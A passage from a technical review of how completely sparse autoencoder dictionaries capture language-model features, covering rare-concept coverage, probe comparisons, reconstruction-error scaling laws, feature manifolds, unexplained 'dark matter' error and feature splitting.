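The three dictionaries differ by a factor of about 11 in live latents, and extrapolating to a billion live latents means going another factor of 80 beyond the largest. Counting the live latents in a dictionary that large would take a much bigger sample than 10 million tokens. All three dictionaries also describe the middle layer of one model from 2024.

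Templeton and colleagues measured frequency by searching for the element's name with a space on each side. This overcounts words such as "lead", which usually mean something other than the element, and misses plurals, indirect references, and every mention followed by a comma or a full stop. These errors probably shift the threshold by a modest factor without changing the trend.

The choice of concepts is a bigger problem. Potatoes and potassium have one-word names whose frequency is easy to look up, but a text can be full of deception without containing the word. A model may also need several distinct features for different kinds of deception, and there is no obvious list of them to search for. The rule could well hold for such concepts too, but the study gives no evidence either way.

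Templeton and colleagues also point out a confound. They trained the SAEs on text very similar to the model's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. The model may therefore represent the concept only weakly, leaving little for a wider SAE to find. Alternatively, the model may represent it well, but the SAE's data may have contained too few examples for the SAE to learn a latent for it. The frequency rule measures a shortfall in the dictionary only in the second case.

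### Concepts expressed by combinations

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstructed activations. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could express by combining a latent for "large non-capital city" with one for "in New York state". Ten thousand general latents form about 50 million pairs, more than the number of latents in any published dictionary.

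This weakens the inference from missing latents to missing features. Claude 3 Sonnet might represent a borough such as Barnet as a combination of "London borough", "north London" and a few other general features. If so, Barnet has no feature of its own for the SAE to miss, and the 60% figure overstates the gap. Or the model may have a separate direction for Barnet that the SAE approximates with several latents, in which case the gap is real. The search can't distinguish these cases, because it finds no Barnet latent in either.

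Combinations alone could produce the frequency rule. The sparsity penalty is lower when an SAE uses one latent instead of three, and the total reduction is largest for combinations that occur often. An SAE with a limited number of latents should therefore give each common combination its own latent and represent the rare ones with several latents. A wider SAE could give single latents to rarer combinations too. The measured threshold would then fall with width even if the model had no dedicated direction for any of the elements or vegetables.

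The distinction hardly matters to someone searching a dictionary by label, because there is no entry for Barnet and they would have to know in advance which combination to look for.

### Dictionaries trained on specialist text

One way to address the confound is to keep the model fixed and change only the SAE's training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this with an existing 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma 2B, a small open model. They started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from the general web corpus the SAE was originally trained on. They then continued training one copy of the SAE on the retrieved text and, for comparison, another on the whole corpus.

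The researchers counted a token as covered if it was among the ten output tokens that any latent promotes most. With the same model, width and sparsity, the specialist dictionary covered significantly more of the tokens that are rare in physics papers, many of them physics terms, than the general dictionary did. How often a subject appears in the SAE's own training data therefore affects coverage, and an SAE can find at least some of what a general dictionary lacks. However, this measures coverage of tokens, and a latent that promotes the token "boson" may not represent the concept of a boson.

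Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective. Standard training minimises the average loss, which lets an SAE do badly on rare material at little cost. They replaced the average with

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ of $M$ and $t$ is a setting called the tilt. With two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, a tilt near zero gives the average, 2, and a tilt of 10 gives 2.93, almost the larger of the two. A high tilt thus makes training concentrate on whatever the SAE reconstructs worst. On a tiny model trained on children's stories, it reduced the worst errors and raised the average error slightly. On physics text, increasing the tilt increased the share of covered tokens that were rare. The cost is that latents become broader and give less precise control over individual concepts.

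Muhamed and colleagues tested the practical value of specialised dictionaries on a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They removed the latents responsible for that reliance, then had the classifier label men and women in both professions. The general dictionaries had 32,768 latents at each site. The researchers specialised them on 8 million tokens, retrieved using only five biographies as the starting point, and repeated the test with every dictionary cut to 4,096 latents. The table shows accuracy for the worst-performing of the four combinations of gender and profession.

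| Dictionaries | Width | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialist | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialist, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The small specialist dictionaries did slightly better than general ones eight times as wide, so well-chosen data can substitute for a good deal of width. The comparison in the bottom half of the table makes the method look better than it is, because the small general dictionaries are arbitrary slices of the large ones and were not trained to work at that size. At full width, retraining the classifier removes nearly all the advantage. Gender is also a common concept, and deleting gendered words works well on this task too.

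Specialisation is an efficient way to study a subject chosen in advance, though it requires sample text, and the quality of that text limits the result. It helps much less with the scale gap as a whole, because covering everything a frontier model knows would take a specialist dictionary for every subject, including those nobody has thought of.

### A board game with a complete list

A board game has a complete list of concepts to search for, which language lacks. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the game Othello from lists of moves alone. Earlier researchers showed that its activations encode the state of the board by using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn a direction in activation space from labelled examples. Each of the 64 squares has three directions, for "empty", "own piece" and "opponent's piece", which makes 192 in all.

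In an experiment published online in early 2024, a researcher trained a version of OthelloGPT with 25 million parameters and checked how many of these directions an SAE would find without labels. Probes reached an AUC above 0.9 for all the directions except the 12 for the four central squares, which left 180 to look for. Only nine of the SAE's 1,024 latents passed the same threshold, and all nine identified whether a particular square was empty, not whose piece was on it.

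A shortage of latents can't be the explanation here, because the dictionary had more than five for every direction on the list. This matters for the boroughs too, since it shows that an SAE can miss something the model encodes even when it has more than enough latents to represent it.

Some of the failure came from the set-up. Moving to earlier layers and letting the encoder and decoder learn separate weights, as readers suggested, raised the count from 9 to 33. One commenter thought the SAE needed 10 to 100 times more training data. The model was also undertrained and made illegal moves about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original OthelloGPT. But another group had trained SAEs of several widths on the original model and reported very similar results, so the model's undertraining probably wasn't the main cause.

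The more serious reply is that the list of concepts may have been the wrong one. A probe can find a direction that separates the labelled cases even if the model doesn't use that direction as a unit. By the later layers, OthelloGPT mainly has to compute which moves are legal, and this depends on lines of pieces more than on single squares. One latent in the experiment fired when five particular squares in a column were all white, and fired more weakly when the neighbouring column had the same pattern. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), which also compares the two methods on OthelloGPT, supports this reading. It reports that SAEs are better at separating out compositional features, while probes mainly detect features useful for classification. If so, the result of nine out of 180 partly measures how far the SAE's way of dividing up the board differs from a human player's, though it would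 still be a problem for anyone who wanted to look up the state of a square.

### Latents against supervised probes

Researchers can also use probes to test a dictionary on ordinary language. If the dictionary has a good latent for a concept, that latent should detect the concept about as well as a probe trained to detect it, and perhaps better if examples are scarce.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those. They also trained classifiers directly on the model's activations, using five standard methods. They then selected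 the method that did best on validation data for each task, first from the standard methods alone and then with the SAE classifiers added, and compared the two selections on unseen test data.

The SAE classifiers were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them in the selection slightly lowered the average test score. They didn't help on average with as few as two training examples, with classes of very unequal size, or with up to half of the labels wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed systematically from the training data, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

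In a preliminary comparison of many dictionaries, width made relatively little difference to detection. Going from 16,000 to 1 million latents should, by the frequency rule, add dedicated latents for concepts about 60 times rarer. Either the tasks used concepts common enough for the small dictionary to have dedicated latents for them, or groups of general latents detected the concepts just as well as dedicated ones. Using more latents per classifier did improve the scores, which suggests the second explanation.

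Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same approach to 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAEs won rose from 2% to 20%. It fell to 9% when they gave the baseline a comparable way to use the whole text. The team's summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes this as a pattern, with promising results disappearing once the team put real effort into the baseline.

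In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on an interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test on a concept that matters for safety. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, even when it was disguised. They trained on some disguises and tested on others, and they included harmless prompts that look dangerous. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 on the test prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new disguises. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

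The information was therefore in the model, but no single latent captured it. Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary couldn't express it with a few latents. The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly or lack some of them. Or it may represent misleading cues as well as the real ones, so that training a classifier doesn't favor the real ones. They suspect a mixture of these. Only missing concepts concern the scale gap, and the experiment can't isolate their effect. They also found that a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction lost 0.04 to 0.05 of AUC on the new distribution, so the dictionary as a whole discards some of the relevant information.

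Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, citing this result and similar ones from other groups, but they did not call SAEs useless. By inspecting latents, they had found that only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before running the comparison, and the fix probably helped the linear probe as well.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. In each one, the researcher already knows the concept and can collect labelled examples of it. An SAE is then at a disadvantage because its reconstruction holds less information than the original activations. They point to the same pattern in a test by Wu and colleagues, where four simpler methods detected 500 concepts better than an SAE did. They think SAEs are strongest when the researcher is looking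 for an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. A probe can't find such a concept because nobody knows what to train it on. They also accept that newer work has produced better results for SAEs on known concepts.

One latent studied by Kantamneni and colleagues illustrates the case for using sparse autoencoders for discovery. It fired on ungrammatical sentences, though no one had trained it to find errors, and many of its apparent mistakes on a standard grammar dataset turned out to be errors in the dataset's labels. Here too, a simple baseline, logistic regression, later flagged many of the same sentences, but the team first checked the labels because of the latent.

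The argument is a good reason not to judge SAEs by detection scores alone, but it makes completeness more important. When researchers know which concepts to look for, they can count the ones the dictionary misses and use probes for those instead. A missing latent for an unknown concept goes unnoticed, and if the frequency rule holds, the missing latents are mostly those for rare concepts. Someone studying headlines can tolerate this, because they need only a few good predictors. But if an auditor is looking for a behaviour that a model shows once in a billion tokens, even the largest published dictionary would probably have no latent for it.

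## What larger dictionaries reconstruct and what they leave out

Measuring reconstruction error doesn't require a list of concepts. If a model writes a feature into the residual stream and the dictionary has no latent for it, that feature's contribution is missing from the reconstruction, even if nobody has thought of the concept. When a wider dictionary has a lower error, it is natural to conclude that its extra latents represent features the smaller one lacked, and that the remaining error comes from features it still lacks.

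Reconstruction error can reflect missing features, but it doesn't measure how many are missing. If all features are equally strong, a billion missing features that each appear once in a billion tokens cause about the same average error as a single missing feature that appears on every token, because both cases average one missing feature per token. An SAE can also lower its error without finding any features, and some of its error may be unrelated to missing latents.

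### OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths on GPT-4, continued each run until it had nearly converged, and fitted a formula to the errors:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

Here $n$ is the width and $k$ is the number of latents active on each token. $L$ is the mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than that guess. With the published coefficients, the three functions of $k$ are

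$$A(k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad B(k) = 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

Widening the dictionary reduces the first term of the error. At $k$ = 50 the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.18, so doubling the width removes 12% of this term, and halving the term takes a dictionary 46 times as wide. Width helps somewhat more when more latents are active, and at $k$ = 128 doubling it removes 14%. The second term, $B(k)$, doesn't contain $n$, so it remains however wide the dictionary is. Doubling the number of active latents lowers it by only 6%.

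The table gives the formula's values at $k$ = 50. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond any dictionary that OpenAI trained.

| Width | Error that more width removes | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14% | 19% | 33% |
| 16 million | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| 1 billion | 4% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 19% | 20% |

At 16 million latents, about 70% of the reconstruction error is a floor that adding latents would not remove. Expanding the dictionary to a billion latents, the low end of OpenAI's estimate for fully mapping a frontier model's concepts, would lower the total error by only four percentage points.

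The first term never reaches zero either, so the formula never implies that the missing features have run out, however wide the dictionary is. An endless supply of ever rarer features would produce a curve like this, which fits the rule that concepts get latents in order of frequency, but the curve doesn't give the total number of features.

The fit also gets worse for larger models. Gao and colleagues compared models of increasing size from the GPT-4 family. With $k$ fixed, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened. If that trend continues beyond GPT-4, the table is optimistic for the frontier models of 2026.

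Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, but they added the term because it made the fit much better. They suggested that activations may contain some other kind of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment behind this suggestion. When OpenAI trained SAEs on random Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real activations of GPT-2 small, which also have 768 dimensions. At an exponent of 0.04, making a dictionary a thousand times as wide removes 24% of the error, and halving the error requires making it 34 million times as wide. Nobody could distinguish such a slow decline from a true floor over the widths that laboratories can train. The 19% may therefore be error that shrinks extremely slowly rather than a true floor, although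 this makes little practical difference.

### What the error costs GPT-4

Squared error treats all directions in the activation alike, but some may have no effect on a model's output while others have a large effect. Gao and colleagues therefore ran GPT-4 with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

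The same dictionary scores 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training compute for that reason.

The 10% figure, which comes from a substitution at only one layer, shows that the error contains information GPT-4 uses. It doesn't mean that the dictionary contains a tenth of GPT-4's features. Language models improve slowly as compute grows, so a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to a fairly small difference in prediction loss. A weaker model with the same average loss would probably make different mistakes from GPT-4 with a damaged layer. The figure also includes all the damage from the substitution, whether it comes from the floor or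 from missing latents.

### Low error without the right features

A low error is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a separate latent for every possible activation. It would contain no information about how the model represents anything. They also consider it unfair to compare errors across widths, because having more latents to choose from makes it easier for a wider dictionary to achieve a lower error, even if its latents are no better.

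Real dictionaries are much less extreme, but the same problem appears at ordinary sizes on artificial data, where researchers know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on data built from 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, where all features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found three. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the failure isn't inevitable. When some features were more common than others, as in language, TopK found 43% and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones.

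These results support the findings from the previous section's search for common concepts, because here the rare features definitely existed and the SAEs still missed them. They also cast doubt on using reconstruction error to judge SAEs, since 67% explained variance would normally be considered reasonable.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. It derives the difference between the loss that an SAE minimises and the loss that would measure recovery of the true features. The two losses agree when the features are extremely sparse. Otherwise, the difference depends largely on how much the feature directions overlap. Training the SAE can't change this overlap because the directions are already fixed in the model.

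SAEs can get similar reconstruction scores on a trained model and on one that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, a family of open language models, with SAEs trained on the same models with randomized weights. In many settings, the reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores were close. A random transformer's activations still have some structure because its input is real text, but they can't contain concepts learned in training.

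### Dictionaries that tile a manifold

Some features span more than one direction in activation space. The days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle. Researchers call these features feature manifolds. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analyzed how they could affect a dictionary as it grows.

In one experiment, small SAEs were trained only on points on a circle. An SAE with four latents covered the circle with four arcs, and one with 24 covered it with shorter arcs, so each latent activated less often. The loss, which includes the sparsity penalty, kept falling slightly as the arcs became shorter. All of these latents describe the same circle, so the SAE could have used the extra ones for other features.

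Michaud and colleagues treat training as a budgeting problem. The SAE has $N$ latents and assigns $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, which is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens. The total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it has $n_i$ latents. If every feature is a single direction, the first latent does all the useful work and a second adds nothing. The best plan is then to give one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, so a wider dictionary always covers more features.

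For manifolds, they assume that the loss falls gradually, as $n^{-b}$, and that the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$. (They write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for $a$ and $b$, but this $\alpha$ isn't defined in the same way as the exponent in OpenAI's law.) The SAE can spend its next latent on a common manifold or on a rare feature that has none. The gain from the $n$th latent on a manifold shrinks as $n^{-(1+b)}$, and the gain from covering the $i$th feature shrinks as $i^{-(1+a)}$. The outcome depends on which of these shrinks faster:

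- If $a < b$, tiling stops paying off sooner. The number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width, which is the benign case.
- If $b < a$, refining common manifolds continues to pay. The number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$, so an ever larger share of the dictionary goes to features it already has.

With $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0.05, for example, a dictionary a thousand times as wide finds only about 125 times as many features. In a simulation with a single common manifold, all other features discrete, and $b$ much smaller than $a$, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents tiled the manifold.

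The loss follows a smooth power law in both the benign case (exponent $a$) and the harmful case (exponent $b$). A falling curve like OpenAI's therefore doesn't establish that the added latents represent new features.

Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence on which case real SAEs are in, but left the question open. Their values of $b$ come from artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, $b$ was about 0.05, and some spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents with the loss still falling. A value of $b$ that low would be harmful for almost any plausible $a$. But all the points on a hollow sphere have the same length, while real features vary in strength. When the team let the length vary, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Tiling such a manifold further would therefore not lower the loss, which the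 team regards as probably the best argument that real dictionaries are in the benign case.

The evidence on $a$ is much weaker. The team ranked the latents of two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries by how often they fire. Frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which the team took to mean an $a$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is $-(1+a)$, so the same measurements give a negative $a$, between about −0.4 and −0.3, which would put the dictionaries in the benign case for any positive $b$. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because tiling itself would distort the measurement by dividing one common feature among many rarer latents.

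If many latents tile one low-dimensional manifold, their directions must crowd together, which is a more direct sign to look for. In dictionaries for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a neighbour in nearly the same direction. Some of the dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but when the team examined them in one dictionary, all the neighbours were dead. The latents that still fired often represented single digits or letters, and the team wonders whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there before the duplicates died during training. Dictionaries for an image-recognition network had many more close neighbours, which may be copies of one another. For language models, this evidence leans towards the benign case, but the largest *Gemma Scope* dictionaries have about a million latents, and tiling could become worthwhile only at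 larger widths.

### The Geometric Wall

OpenAI fitted its scaling law at a single layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues asked how the law varies from layer to layer, using all 844 residual-stream dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These cover all 68 layers of the two models.

In this study, the manifold is the whole cloud of activations at a layer, not one feature. Zaher and colleagues measured several of its properties, and the two most important are intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions one can move in while staying on the manifold, which is one for a circle and two for the surface of a ball. Curvature is how quickly the manifold bends away from a flat approximation. An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few straight directions, so higher values of either property could make reconstruction harder.

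The researchers estimated how fast the error falls with width at each layer. The rate was lowest in the middle and final layers and highest about five-sixths of the way through the model. OpenAI took its measurement at the same relative depth, and its rate at $k$ = 50 was within about 0.03 of this peak. OpenAI may have studied GPT-4 at one of the depths where width helps most, though a match at one layer between two model families could be a coincidence.

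Curvature was the best single predictor of the rate in both models. Because geometry and depth change together, the team tested predictions on held-out blocks of neighbouring layers. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83% of the variance there in one model and 96% in the other, more than any formula based on depth alone. The geometry therefore adds predictive information beyond the fact that middle layers are harder.

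Because curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together in real models, the team built 150 artificial manifolds in which they varied independently, including 13 that were exactly flat. They trained SAEs with widths from 256 to 4,096 on each one, always with 32 active latents. Among the manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the two properties had clearly different effects:

| Share of variance explained by | Rate at which width reduces the error | Error at the largest width |
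|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature alone | 9% | 51% |
| Both | 90% | 76% |

A manifold's intrinsic dimension mainly determines how quickly reconstruction improves as the SAE gets wider, and its curvature mainly determines how much error remains at the largest width. SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly.

This appears to conflict with the result for Gemma, where curvature was the best predictor of the rate. Zaher and colleagues explain that a high floor flattens the error curve, so a fit that leaves out the floor underestimates the rate. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B where they could fit a floor, the rate fitted without one fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, while the rate fitted with one stayed between 0.38 and 0.40.

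The evidence from real models is thin. It comes from two models in one family, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Only two widths are available at every layer: 16,000 and 65,000 for the smaller model, and 16,000 and 128,000 for the larger one. Two widths aren't enough to tell whether error is falling slowly or has a high floor, so the researchers could fit floors at only six layers. Among those six, the layers with greater curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. The widest dictionaries were also the furthest from fully trained, which would raise their error and could be mistaken for a floor.

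It is doubtful that curvature creates a permanent floor on reconstruction error. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that any combination of $k$ latents lies in a flat space, which a curved manifold must leave. But an SAE can use different latents for different parts of the manifold, and with enough of them it can make each flat piece arbitrarily small. Shi and colleagues make essentially this objection. They argue that a curved manifold may need more latents for a finer approximation, but that curvature alone doesn't establish that some error remains at infinite width. In their main text, Zaher and colleagues claim only that width reduces the residual slowly over the sizes people can train.

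If so, an SAE on a curved manifold either leaves the error in place or uses more latents to cover the manifold in smaller flat pieces, the tiling that Michaud and colleagues describe. In both cases, widening the SAE does not add a matching number of new concepts.

### What the error vector contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, subtracted each reconstruction from the real activation to study what the error contains, not only how large it is. They used about 247,000 activations per model from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the published dictionaries for those models.

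The first test was to predict the error from the activation with a linear map, which is a single matrix fitted by regression. If an SAE has no latents for some group of directions, whatever the activation contains along those directions ends up in the error, and a matrix can recover it from the activation. Depending on the dictionary and layer, the best matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, typically about half. Predicting only the size of the error was easier, with 70% to 95% of the variance explained. SAEs tend to make their reconstructions too small, but the matrix wasn't just correcting for this, because its predictions pointed in clearly different directions from the activations.

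Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the error linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The linear error shrank as dictionaries became wider at the same sparsity. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased more than tenfold. It fell somewhat at the other layers they tested, but those layers have too few dictionaries to be sure.

They extended the trends for one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B to larger widths and divided the error into the following parts:

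- Absent features: linear error that disappears as the dictionary grows.
- Persistent linear error: the part that a matrix can predict but that remains in the extrapolation even at very large widths.
- Nonlinear error: the part that stays the same as the dictionary grows.

People usually mean only the first when they refer to missing latents. For the second, Engels and colleagues suggest that SAEs may not readily learn certain subspaces, and that researchers could represent these with a small set of dense directions alongside the sparse latents.

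They then tested whether nonlinear error differs in kind from linear error. They trained one new SAE on the linear error of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary and another on its nonlinear error. If nonlinear error consisted of features that the original dictionary hadn't learned, the two new SAEs should do about equally well. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance in that error unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the direction expected if nonlinear error is different in kind, but they are small. An SAE can evidently still find some describable patterns in nonlinear error.

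When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the amount added, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

Another possible explanation is that the dictionary contains the right directions but the encoder, which has only one step, chooses the wrong ones. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder's directions and replaced the encoder with a slower search method. Total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. At least for these dictionaries, choosing better among the existing latents doesn't solve the problem.

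The linear test can count error from missing features as nonlinear, which matters directly for the scale gap. Suppose that 25% of an activation's variance is missing from the reconstruction, that all of it belongs to features without latents, and that the missing and found features are uncorrelated and spread evenly over all directions. A matrix can't separate the two groups, so its best prediction of the error is a quarter of the activation. This prediction explains only 25% of the error's variance, and the test would count the other 75% as nonlinear even though all of it came from ordinary missing features. A very large number of rare features in superposition might resemble this case.

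That explanation can't fully account for the middle layers, however. Under the same assumptions, the nonlinear part would shrink along with the total. If a wider dictionary cut the missing share from 25% to 20%, the nonlinear part would fall from 19% of the activation's variance to 16%, but Engels and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant. This constancy is therefore better evidence than the failure of linear prediction that the model of the representation is wrong.

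*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the link between linear error and missing latents. It compares SAEs trained only on clinical text with general *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it, so training on clinical text reduced linear error much more than nonlinear error. The simplest explanation is that the general dictionaries lacked latents for clinical features and the clinical SAEs learned them.

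These measurements aren't interchangeable with OpenAI's floor. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers use the name "dark matter" for several different quantities. OpenAI's floor is a constant in a curve fitted to GPT-4, while nonlinear error is what remains after a regression on Gemma or Llama activations. The persistent linear error would count towards a floor like OpenAI's but not towards nonlinear error.

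### Errors that hurt more than random noise

Engels and colleagues also discuss a 2024 finding by the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee, who compared SAE errors with random errors in GPT-2 small. He measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed when he replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and when he replaced it with a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the SAE reconstruction changed the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. The gap remained when he changed only one token, so it didn't come from errors building up across a text.

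He called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall just where the model was sensitive. Later work suggests a less alarming explanation. Real activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a random change mostly falls in directions that have little effect on the model. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Lee and Heimersheim compared SAE errors with random changes that follow the variation of real activations, and found that ordinary SAE errors had much the same effect. Engels and colleagues likewise report that the apparent pathology disappears when the random change points along the difference between two real activations.

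SAE errors don't seem unusually harmful for errors of their kind, but they lie in directions that the model uses. Missing features and badly approximated manifolds would each produce such errors, so the finding can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Lee and Heimersheim's results differed for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These SAEs tend to have a large reconstruction error but change the model's predictions little, which is another reason not to treat the size of the error as a measure of missing concepts.

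Activations also seem to contain structure that a list of active latents doesn't capture. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), researchers built artificial activations by adding latents together. Real GPT-2 activations sit on a plateau, where small changes hardly affect the output. The artificial ones lacked this plateau, even when the researchers copied statistical and geometric properties of the latents. The missing structure could be particular combinations of latents, or something the dictionary doesn't represent at all.

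### How much of the error to blame on missing latents

The linear error that falls as dictionaries grow is the part of the error most likely to come from missing latents. It also shrinks when researchers train on the relevant text, and it contains patterns that people can describe. In OpenAI's law, it corresponds to the first term, which is about 30% of the error for a 16-million-latent dictionary at $k$ = 50. Width alone would probably recover at most that much as new features, because some of the decline may come from tiling or from having more latents to choose from.

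The error that doesn't shrink as dictionaries get wider suggests that sparse autoencoders assume the wrong structure for the model's representations. Curved or high-dimensional structure, dense subspaces and noise could each produce this error, and the experiments on Gemma can't yet show how much each contributes. Undertrained dictionaries may also account for part of it. To reconstruct a frontier model's activations faithfully, changing the form of the dictionary looks more promising than making the same kind of dictionary a hundred times wider.

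For someone looking for rare concepts, the four percentage points between 16 million and a billion latents can matter more than the large floor. Those four points could include hundreds of millions of features that each appear too seldom to affect the average, while the floor could come from a few dozen dense directions that are present on every token. Circuit researchers include both kinds of error in their diagrams as "error nodes", without separating them.

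## Whether there is a definite number of features to find

Researchers can test whether a model has a fixed list of features by comparing dictionaries trained on it. If the list exists, a wider dictionary should contain everything in a narrower one plus some additions, and two dictionaries of the same width should mostly agree. Real dictionaries meet these expectations only partly, and some of their disagreements come from how SAEs are trained, so those aren't evidence about the model.

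### More detail and more coverage

Templeton and colleagues compared latents with similar directions across their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The single San Francisco latent in the dictionary with 1 million latents is replaced by two in the dictionary with 4 million and by eleven narrower ones in the dictionary with 34 million, a pattern called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary already covered the city, so the extra latents add detail.

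The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes. The smallest has no such group in that neighbourhood of directions, and its nearest latents seem unrelated to earthquakes. Here the extra width added coverage, unless the smallest dictionary has earthquake latents somewhere the team didn't look.

The number of San Francisco latents grew about as fast as the number of live latents. If every concept split at that rate, the largest dictionary would cover nothing that the smallest lacked. The earthquake latents suggest otherwise, but two hand-picked examples can't show how much of a wider dictionary is new.

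### Stitching two dictionaries together

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a method called stitching, in which researchers add one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

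Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so the team compared the latents' directions instead. For GPT-2 small, they classed a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, because adding such latents tended to reduce the error. They classed the rest as refined versions of existing latents.

In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger one's latents (43%) were new. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 22% higher than on other tokens, compared with 13% for the larger dictionary. The other 879 mostly cover what the smaller dictionary covered with 768, but swapping them in usually lowers both the error and the number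 of latents active on each token.

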